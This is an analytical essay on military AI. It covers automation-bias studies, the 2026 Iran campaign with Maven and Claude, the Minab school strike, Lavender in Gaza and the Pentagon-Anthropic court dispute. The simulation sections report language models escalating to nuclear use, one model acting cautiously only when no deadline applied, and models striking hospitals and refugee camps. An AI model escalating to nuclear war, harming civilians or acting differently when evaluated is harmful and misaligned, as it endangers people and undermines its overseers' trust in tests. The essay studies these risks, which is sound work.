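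A fall of six percentage points in a few months is large for such experienced doctors. But this was an observational study that compared two periods without assigning doctors to groups. The centres did more colonoscopies in the later period, so tiredness or a different mix of patients may account for some of the fall. A comparison group of doctors who never used the software would have helped to show whether they did.

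Junior staff who rely on AI might never learn to do the work themselves. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Students who could ask a standard chatbot for help did 48 percent better on mathematics practice problems than students without it, but 17 percent worse in a later exam that neither group could use it for. A version that gave hints written with teachers, instead of answers, improved practice scores even more and largely avoided the harm. A new analyst who learns to read imagery with the answers already on the screen is in a similar position to the students with the standard chatbot, although intelligence analysis is very different from school mathematics.

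Whether a loss of skill matters depends on how often staff have to work without the tool. Suppose a staff makes the right call 80 percent of the time before it adopts a tool and 88 percent of the time with it, but after a year is right only 70 percent of the time without it. If the tool is available for a share *u* of decisions, the average is 88*u* + 70(1 − *u*), which is above 80 only when *u* is more than about 56 percent. A headquarters with reliable power and communications would clearly benefit from the tool, but a unit that expects jamming half the time would average 79 percent, slightly worse than if it had never adopted the tool.

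Even the average overstates the tool's value in war, because an enemy who can cut the unit's communications will probably do so during an attack, when the decisions matter most. Regular drills without the tool could keep the lower figure nearer 80, though some decisions would then be made at 80 instead of 88. Those drills could also supply the later test that a trial needs, so a force would get the measurement with almost no extra work.

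### From the laboratory to combat

Some differences between these studies and combat suggest that AI support will help soldiers more than the averages indicate. In *AutoAnalysis*, people recruited from online task platforms gained less from AI than other participants, whereas armed forces employ trained staff who have a stake in the result. The third DASH trial also clearly showed that stress and overload make people perform worse unaided, which leaves more for a tool to improve.

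Other differences suggest the opposite. Reviewers in war get less feedback on their mistakes, and the enemy adapts to the program. Horowitz and Kahn's study also found that people switch their answers more when a task is harder, which suggests that they will defer to the program more in poor visibility or at high speed, when it may also be less accurate.

Experiments on individuals can't capture the effects of rank. An analyst may hesitate to overrule an AI-generated list that the commander has already praised. Kahn and colleagues point out that a force's standing procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. A unit that then followed wrong advice would be obeying orders, so training in automation bias would not help. They suggest testing this with teams.

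Ignoring the machine can also kill people. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Under the three-way test, the crew spoiled a right answer. A force that measured only how often its staff caught the machine's mistakes would miss errors of this kind.

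### Training, division of work and forced delay

Official documents mention training more than any other remedy, but the evidence that it works is suggestive at best. The West Point result is consistent with training being helpful. In the nine-country study, people who knew a little about AI relied on it most, which is a reason to worry about short courses. But that study compared different people at one time and did not train anyone. A force could test a course directly by giving it to half its analysts and comparing how many planted errors each half catches.

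The training course should probably include examples of the system failing, because trainees who only see it work correctly learn to stop checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

Changing how people and software share the work may help more than asking people to be careful. In the newer meta-analysis, teams that divided a task between the person and the AI did better than teams in which both worked on all of it. This association doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement, but simple arithmetic shows why it could. Suppose 60 of 100 vehicles are on open ground and 40 are in towns.

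| Who labels the vehicles | Open ground | Towns | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program labels all | 57 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 81 |
| Analysts label all | 48 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 78 |
| Program on open ground, analysts in towns | 57 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 87 |

The divided arrangement does better than both, and nobody has to decide case by case whether to overrule the machine. It works only if staff can tell the cases apart in advance, for example by terrain, and have records good enough to show whether people or the machine do better in each. If the enemy moves its decoys to open ground, staff have to change the division.

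When people review the system's answers, it may matter whether they form their own first. In both aircraft experiments, participants gave an answer before they saw any advice. An analyst who sees an image already labelled "military vehicle, 94 percent" has no first answer to defend, and so may defer to the system more often than the cadets did.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that make people think before they accept advice. In an experiment with 199 participants, some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing people a recommendation and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which is another reason not to judge a tool by how much its operators like it.

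In a busy targeting cell, a forced delay of 30 seconds would use up over 40 percent of a 72-second slot, and an analyst who just waits for the timer gains nothing from it. Slowing down only when the analyst's label differs from the program's would take less time. Suppose the program is right on 90 percent of yes-or-no labels, analysts working separately are right on 80 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 vehicles, both would be right about 72 and both wrong about two. Their labels would differ on the other 26, which would go to a slower check, perhaps by a second analyst with another image. If that check is right more than about 70 percent of the time, this arrangement labels more vehicles correctly than the program alone. At 85 percent, it would get about 94 of the 100 right.

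The real gain would be smaller, since some of their mistakes would coincide. Analysts would also practise on every vehicle instead of waiting for a drill. But the arrangement takes a lot of their time, and it can't catch a site that a program has already dropped from the list, because no analyst has given a first answer on it.

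## What has wartime use shown?

The US military used AI more heavily in its 2026 war with Iran than in any earlier conflict, according to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026). That makes the war an obvious place to look for evidence that trials can't supply, but most of what the public knows comes from officials praising the software or from anonymous sources. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed (Al-Monitor, 2026).

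### What Maven and Claude did in Iran

The air and missile campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the Maven Smart System worked in the campaign. Maven gathered enemy positions from radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications, and put them on one shared map. It then identified which friendly unit was best placed to strike a target, and suggested a route and munitions.

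Anthropic's Claude had been part of the system since late 2024. Commanders could use it to list radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Annett and Giordano's warning applies here because the system that helped choose a target also helped assess the result.

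Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) adds that Claude drafted a legal justification for each strike. If so, a military lawyer short of time may have started from a finished argument for the attack.

According to every official account, people approved the strikes. RTÉ reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command and ran the campaign, said humans would always decide what to shoot and when. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate that "AI is not making lethal decisions". No published evidence contradicts them, but neither man described what an approver had to check. Lyngaas points out that the law makes commanders responsible for the decision but sets no explicit limit on how far AI may shape the steps before it.

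### Where the figures come from

The figure of about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours spread through a Washington Post report of 4 March, and later writers interpreted it differently. Kane and Chaudhry cite the Post as saying that Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets. Military Times, also citing the Post, says the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates, which enabled US forces to hit more than 1,000 targets. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran*, a brief on the same report, also treats 1,000 as the number struck. That reading is safer, but the number of targets the software proposed is unknown.

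Klare cites a White House accounting of 8 April for the total of 13,000 in 38 days, which counted targets. Kane and Chaudhry write of 13,000 "strikes" and cite Pentagon data reported by Breaking Defense. Targets and strikes are different measures, since a single target can take several missiles. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* attributes both the opening-day figure and the total to Central Command, so the numbers seem to come from the US government, not an independent count.

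Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 342 a day. That is consistent with an estimate Al-Monitor relays from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. Neither figure measures accuracy. The White House said that all 13,000 were legitimate military targets, while Klare notes that The New York Times and other outlets reported the destruction of civilian facilities.

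### How long could anyone have looked?

Nobody has published how many people reviewed the targets or how long they took, so any estimate depends on assumptions. Suppose each person spends a full 12-hour shift reviewing targets and gives each one the same amount of time.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* offers two reference points for the number of staff. It quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the Iraq war. The corps used roughly 20 people, while the earlier cell had more than 2,000. The table also includes teams of ten and one, because Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one before the war.

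| Reviewers | 1,000 targets a day | 500 a day | 300 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 seconds | 86 seconds | 2.4 minutes |
| 10 | 7 minutes | 14 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 20 | 14 minutes | 29 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 2,000 | 24 hours | 48 hours | 80 hours |

These are minutes of staff time for each target. If an imagery specialist, a targeting analyst and a lawyer must each review every target, each has less than five of the 14 minutes. But staff had picked many of the opening targets before the war started. If twenty people spread the same 1,000 reviews over five days, they would have 72 minutes for each target.

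The pace of the campaign shows that a civilian-harm team of one could not have properly examined every opening-day target, even if asked to. It doesn't prove that people approved targets in seconds. An average also hides differences between targets, since a headquarters might spend hours on a command bunker in Tehran and almost no time on a barracks that had been in the database for years.

More time wouldn't necessarily have improved the review either. An analyst could spend an hour on an outdated record and still approve the target, while someone with a current photograph might notice a football pitch within two minutes.

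### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Other counts range from at least 168 to more than 170 dead.

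The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, reported by Military Times, found that the school was walled off from the compound between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had its own website. In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff entered it into Maven with that label, and Maven recommended it as one of the targets for the first day.

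In early March, Central Command's preliminary review found that the United States was probably responsible. The Pentagon began its full investigation that month and has not released the report, though officials told Bloomberg that it had been almost complete for several months. Its findings are publicly known only through unnamed officials, who described a series of smaller failures: the old data, a White House demand for an overwhelming opening assault that left less time to finalise targets, staff cuts, and too much reliance on Maven.

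The only published official inquiry is by a UN fact-finding mission. In September, it concluded that US forces had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and that their failure was worse than negligence, the Los Angeles Times reports. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that both this attack and a strike on the town of Lamerd that killed 22 people were war crimes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The finding isn't binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would use. But the attacker has the duty to verify targets, so the finding doesn't depend on what the software did.

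| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Bad data | The main database listed the school as a military site years after it had changed | Why the 2019 observation never reached that database |
| Human and organisational error | Officials describe a rushed schedule, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Whether such a review would have caught the mistake |
| AI | Maven processed the site, and some staff expected it to flag stale information | Whether those staff handled this target, whether Claude ranked it, and whether US forces would have hit it anyway |

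The evidence for bad data is strong, because outsiders can check the satellite images. The evidence on the schedule and the staffing comes from several officials with direct knowledge, but they chose what to disclose. The evidence against the AI is the weakest. As The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* rightly points out, no reporting so far shows that the software chose to attack the school by itself.

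Some public statements go further than this evidence, either in clearing AI or in blaming it. Former military officials told Semafor in March that "Humans — not AI" were to blame. In a letter to the president, two senior House Democrats listed the strike as an example of AI misuse and said it may have followed a chatbot's faulty advice, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. No published evidence shows that a chatbot recommended the school as a target.

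"Human error" and "over-reliance on AI" are also compatible explanations, since an analyst who skips a check because they believe the software has done it is making an error by over-relying on the software. Some Central Command staff apparently believed that Maven would catch stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials couldn't explain why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is responsible for neither the data nor spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software was at fault. On that account, the people feeding data into Maven and the company that built it each thought someone else was responsible for the check.

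A paper database could have contained the same error, and a rushed staff without Maven might have bombed the school too. Maven may still have made the error more dangerous. Officials said it cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes. The slower work was partly drudgery, but someone doing it might have opened the file and looked at a recent picture.

The public may wait a long time for a better account. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The House version of the defence bill would give the Pentagon 30 days after completion to send the report to the House Armed Services Committee. But the Pentagon still describes the investigation as ongoing, so it could delay the start of those 30 days.

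### The September hearing

On 16 September, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI in Washington. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) listed witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and an ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts Boston. Nobody came from the Pentagon, Central Command or Palantir, so no witness could explain how Maven's users had reviewed targets. The hearing took place a day before the UN mission's findings became public and several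 days before Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon investigation. Its warning about human approval fits what officials later said about Minab, where a target passed through a process involving many people. But the warning is an argument about risk and doesn't establish how often approval fails.

### Lavender and the Gospel

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. A companion system, the Gospel, recommends buildings as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that it produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war, whereas the military had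 previously found about 50 a year there.

According to the officers, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's suggestions by hand about two weeks into the war, found some 90 percent were right, and then got permission to use it widely. This was a real test of the share of suggestions that were correct, the number a targeting staff most needs. But one officer said the length of the list depended on where commanders set the threshold, and that a looser definition of a militant brought in police and civil defence workers. The 90 percent figure no longer applied once the threshold changed.

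Even at 90 percent accuracy, a list of 37,000 would contain about 3,700 people marked by mistake. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. That check would catch Lavender's mistakes only when the person marked was a woman.

The Israeli military denies most of this. It said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently. It has acknowledged that the Gospel helps produce targets quickly, and says a person identifies targets separately.

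The rules may have required an independent examination that officers under pressure reduced to 20 seconds. Records of how long each review took and how many suggestions analysts rejected could settle the matter, but the military has not published them. If the officers are right, Gaza is also a more direct test of AI than Minab, because Lavender itself inferred who was a militant, whereas at Minab people had entered the wrong label years before.

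### Camouflage in Ukraine

Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones and deploys them at the front against Russia. He told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets, "because they are all still camouflaged." This is one manufacturer's estimate, given without data, but a company has little reason to understate what its product can do. If he is right, a crew that searched only where the software pointed would miss most targets.

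The same article, citing Defense Department data, puts Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60 percent. That weakness doesn't explain Minab, because a program that recognised every vehicle could still have been given a school labelled as military.

Matviyuk had no inside knowledge of the Minab strike, but in March he guessed that US forces had fired at coordinates someone had given them, and that the main problem was how close the school was to a military site. Later reporting supports him on the coordinates, but he seems to have been wrong about the cause, because the database listed the school itself as a military site.

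### What users say they gained

One claimed benefit, largely separate from targeting, is faster intelligence sharing. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, told lawmakers that AI tools rapidly downgraded highly classified intelligence during the Iran war so that drone operators could get it sooner, according to National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use*. Before sharing a secret report, staff have to remove or disguise whatever would reveal its source. CSIS describes a similar feature in Maven that uses a language model to help staff apply disclosure policy when sharing with allies.

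This could protect lives, for example if a crew learns in time that a vehicle carries civilians. But a hasty edit could leave in a sentence that exposes an informant. Conley's account, as reported, does not include the time saved or the number of reports that revealed too much.

Maven also gathers data that people used to collect by hand. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, said that staff had once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. On a 12-hour shift, that leaves about 22 minutes for analysis. If software halved the gathering time, an analyst could have more than six hours for analysis, as long as commanders did not use the extra time to demand more targets. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but offers no measurement of either. The exercise comparison with the Iraq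 war cell is better evidence, but it measures productivity and does not show how many targets were correct.

Since Minab, Palantir has added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. This may be the most useful thing AI does in targeting, because a program can compare thousands of old records with new images without getting tired. But it could also encourage the assumption that did harm before, if staff stop checking because they expect the software to do it.

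### What the record can and can't settle

For engineered risk, the Iran campaign has exposed a serious failure mode in which a wrong label in an old database can lead to a missile strike because nobody catches it. The campaign has not shown how often this happens. The Minab strike became known because it killed so many children in a place with a website and clear satellite coverage, but a mistaken strike on an isolated house might never be discovered.

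The record shows more about operator trust. If the officials are right, some staff relied on Maven for a check that its maker says it was not responsible for, which is a clear case of uncalibrated trust. The number of staff who did so is unknown.

Wartime use has shown almost nothing about human judgement, because nobody has compared the decisions of staff who used Maven with those of staff who did not. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) argues that there is no evidence that Maven's AI targeting reduced harm or improved accuracy. This is a fair answer to officials who present such gains as fact. But a rise in deaths after the military adopted AI would not show that AI caused the increase, since deaths also rise when a force strikes more targets or accepts more risk to civilians.

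The Pentagon probably has much of the missing information, but it has not published how many targets Maven proposed in Iran, how many of those were rejected by human reviewers, how long reviews took, which strikes involved Claude, or how many sites were misidentified. A modest audit would help even if most of this stayed classified. Outsiders with security clearances could draw 300 of the 13,000 targets at random and compare each one with imagery from just before the strike. If they found no mistakes, they could say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate was below about 1 percent, which would still allow for up to about 130 wrong targets.

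## Which decisions should stay closed to AI, and who decides?

An audit of the strikes on Iran could show how often the software and its users were wrong, but not whether a machine should make such decisions if it were almost never wrong. Someone who wants to keep AI out of a decision may think the system isn't good enough yet, in which case the exclusion should end once it is. Or they may think a person must decide however good the system becomes. Both views support the same rule today, so the difference is easy to miss until a supplier offers a better system.

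One way to tell whether an objection to using AI is one of principle is to imagine a system that passes every test of reliability, trust and judgement, and makes a tenth as many mistakes as a good human staff. An objection that still applies to that system is one of principle.

### Lethal force, nuclear launch and surveillance

The strongest objection to letting AI decide on lethal force is about accountability. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine, which holds that a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability. An armed force can give a program authority to act but can't hold it accountable by court-martial. *AI In The Line Of Fire*, an article about AI and nuclear decisions, describes the resulting "responsibility gap", in which it is unclear whether the operator, the developers or even the system should answer for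 a bad recommendation.

This is a good reason to require a named person to answer for each use of a system, but it doesn't show that the person must approve each shot. A captain who switches on a gun that shoots down incoming missiles can fairly answer for what it hits if the captain knew its limits. Similarly, under the law of armed conflict, people who plan an attack can meet part of their duty to verify targets by restricting where and when a weapon operates. Some philosophers also object that it is degrading to be killed when nobody considered the victim, but a gunner firing artillery at a map reference doesn't consider the victims individually either. So for narrow tasks, the main objection to machines using lethal force is that they aren't good enough yet, especially at telling civilians from fighters.

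For nuclear launch, legitimacy is a stronger argument than accountability against letting AI decide, since there may be no court left afterwards to hold anyone accountable. A launch can commit a whole population to a war that destroys it, and nobody can reverse the decision. In a democracy, citizens have given that authority to a leader, however unwisely chosen, and not to a program or its developers. Making fewer errors than the leader would not give a program that authority.

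The objection to mass domestic surveillance is to the activity itself, whoever or whatever makes the final decision, so a better AI system makes the problem worse. Suppose 200 million people each send ten messages a day, and an agency has 1,000 analysts who can each read 500 a day. The agency can read one message in 4,000, while a language model could read them all. The shortage of analysts used to protect people whom the state had no reason to suspect. Requiring a human to approve every arrest would not restore that protection, because the model would already have read everyone's messages.

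### Could a machine be more humane?

In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, challenge the assumption that keeping a person in charge makes war less cruel. They accept that people and machines each have strengths, but argue that combining them doesn't always work, because fast wars will require decisions sooner than people can make them.

Hill and Gerras expect overloaded staff to improvise. Staff may approve recommendations in bundles, accept them without checking, or change the system's settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. An officer who approves 50 strikes as one package is only supervising, even if the force still says a human is in the loop. They conclude that an AI designed to weigh risks to people might choose more compassionately than a person using an AI designed only for decision support.

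Their article is about fast conventional war, but its introduction extends the question to nuclear weapons. The argument is somewhat persuasive there too. A leader woken at night with minutes to decide may be terrified, badly briefed or angry. A government could instead decide in peacetime how much risk to accept before striking, and a machine would apply that policy without panic.

The evidence for greater compassion is thin, though. Hill and Gerras cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others, in which people judged job applicants to be less human if they believed an algorithm had selected them. That is a reason to worry about how target lists affect the people who read them, but it doesn't show that a machine would treat the people on the list any better. Somebody would also have to specify what compassion means, for example how many of its own soldiers a force should risk to spare one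 enemy civilian. Developers would then have to train the system to pursue that goal in unfamiliar situations, which they can't yet do reliably.

The case for speed is also weaker for nuclear weapons. In a fast air battle, a person who pauses may lose. But a country with missile submarines hidden at sea can usually retaliate even after an attack, so its leader can doubt a warning and wait, which makes the human bottleneck that Hill and Gerras want to remove a safeguard.

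*AI In The Line Of Fire* responds that people recognised false alarms in 1979; in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disbelieved a satellite warning of American missiles; and in 1995, when Russian forces detected a Norwegian research rocket. Lin made a similar point about the training tape that caused the 1979 alarm. Human doubt was valuable in these cases, but they don't show that it is dependable. Three correct decisions out of three would be statistically consistent with people getting such alarms wrong as much as 63 percent of the time. The sample is also biased, because a wrong decision might have left nobody to write the history.

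### Promises about nuclear weapons

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, and the other two are Israel and North Korea. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the principle together in November 2024.

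These are political statements, and no treaty lets one state inspect another's command system to check them. They also vary in scope. A state can promise that a human will decide to launch and still let AI produce the warning, the estimate of enemy intent and the list of options. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 went further by promising a human in the loop for all actions critical to *informing* the president's decision as well as executing it.

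The framework attached to Biden's 2024 memorandum turned that promise into a rule for agencies, but Memorandum 11 rescinded it. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 still states a policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. So the American commitment survives, but its public terms are now weaker on the information that reaches the president, though a classified annex could contain more. There is no public evidence that the United States plans to automate a launch.

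States have a motive to break such promises. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. An enemy might be more afraid of retaliation that nobody can call off. That lack of control would also make a false alarm far more dangerous.

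### A nuclear crisis played by language models

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models behave as leaders in a nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two invented superpowers, loosely based on the early Cold War rivals, through crises such as a dispute over resources or a threat to a regime's survival.

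On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that pushed the action one to three steps higher, and the opponent was not told that this was unintended.

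At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent of games reached threats of a strategic strike. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. In two of these cases, GPT-5.2 had picked a lower step and the accident rule raised it, while in the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

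| Model | Games won with no deadline | Games won with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 38% | 79% |

GPT-5.2 changed most when a game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. An evaluator who had seen only the open-ended games would have called it a cautious adviser. Different crises had different deadlines, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story, but the result is a good reason to test any adviser both with and without a deadline.

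The 95 percent figure calls for more caution because the game's rules encouraged escalation. On each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that held back was likely to lose, as GPT-5.2 did. The scoring did not count the allies, trade and cities that real leaders may lose if they use a nuclear weapon. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

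### The same question, asked five times

Jensen and colleagues, at CSIS and the company Scale AI, used a simpler test. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising and how the text described the stakes. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 responses. For escalation, the models chose among doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

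Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers, though they threatened it in 8 to 22 percent. Payne's result looks like the opposite partly because it counts whole games rather than single answers. Payne's games had two players and lasted about 16 turns on average. If each player had independently used a nuclear weapon on 2 percent of turns, about half the games would still have included nuclear use. The rest of the difference probably comes from the scoring rules and from having models play out a rivalry instead of answering a single question. Only GPT-5.2 appeared in both studies in the same version.

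The models' inconsistency is more worrying for a staff that wants advice. When the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers matched only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A minister who asked once would see one confident recommendation and not know that asking again might produce a different one. Asking several times would at least expose the disagreement, but a consistent answer isn't necessarily safe. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

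The models' answers also varied with the country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real doctrine, since states differ in how early they threaten nuclear use. Differences caused by the language a model reasons in are harder to justify. Jensen and colleagues describe an experiment, apparently the one in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

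### Choosing to bomb a hospital

Most military decisions involve conventional targets. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulations of an air war, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each simulation, a single model played six countries over 14 turns and chose up to three actions per country each turn. Half of the 30 available actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as power stations, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

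Llama attacked at least one civilian target in about 67 percent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in about 17 percent. The average number of expected civilian deaths from a strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These death estimates are rough values taken from past attacks and serve only to compare the models.

In one respect the models did better than those percentages suggest. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes in a simulation with up to 252 actions, while random choices would have produced about 42. But the menu labelled the targets plainly, so Llama did not misidentify a building, as happened at Minab. An officer who knowingly ordered an attack on a refugee camp even once in 70 decisions would face prosecution.

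Drinkall warns that the models may have been more aggressive because half of their options were strikes. The models are also old, and engineers could stop a targeting tool from offering protected sites at all. The study did not include human players for comparison, and neither did those by Payne or by Jensen and colleagues. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive.

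Simulated games can therefore show that a failure is possible, which models are more prone to it, and which changes in wording or time pressure trigger it. They can't show how often it would happen in a real war, where the incentives differ and a staff stands between the model and the weapon. They also test only whether a system is good enough, so a model that played a thousand games without using a nuclear weapon would have no more right to decide on a launch.

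### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified US networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but still barred the government from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

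In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the later court opinion.

In his public statement that day, Amodei said that frontier models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He thus presented the limit on weapons as one that better technology could lift, but he opposed mass domestic surveillance on principle, calling it incompatible with democratic values.

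The Pentagon said it wanted to do neither of these things. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal, and that the department would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed less about these uses than about who should decide whether to allow them.

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Claude had been inside Maven when the war with Iran began on 28 February, so the Pentagon was using the model in a war when it declared it a risk. This is awkward but not necessarily inconsistent, because the suppliers a force already depends on pose the greatest risk to it.

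### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside the designation made under one of them. As National Law Review explains, that statute concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the court found that it did not cover a company enforcing its contract in good faith. Judge Rita Lin also found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it.

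On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other statute, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate how a product works. The majority held that Anthropic did this by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a passage in which the judges accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but said that the law concerns what Anthropic does, not its motives.

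Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her objection seems sound as policy, whatever the right reading of the statute. A buyer can plan around a supplier's limit only if the supplier has disclosed it, and suppliers who fear exclusion for stating their limits may disclose fewer of them.

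Both rulings can stand because they interpret different laws. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for the department, but the appeals court's ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic said it was considering whether to seek further review. Neither court had to decide whether autonomous weapons or mass surveillance are acceptable uses of AI.

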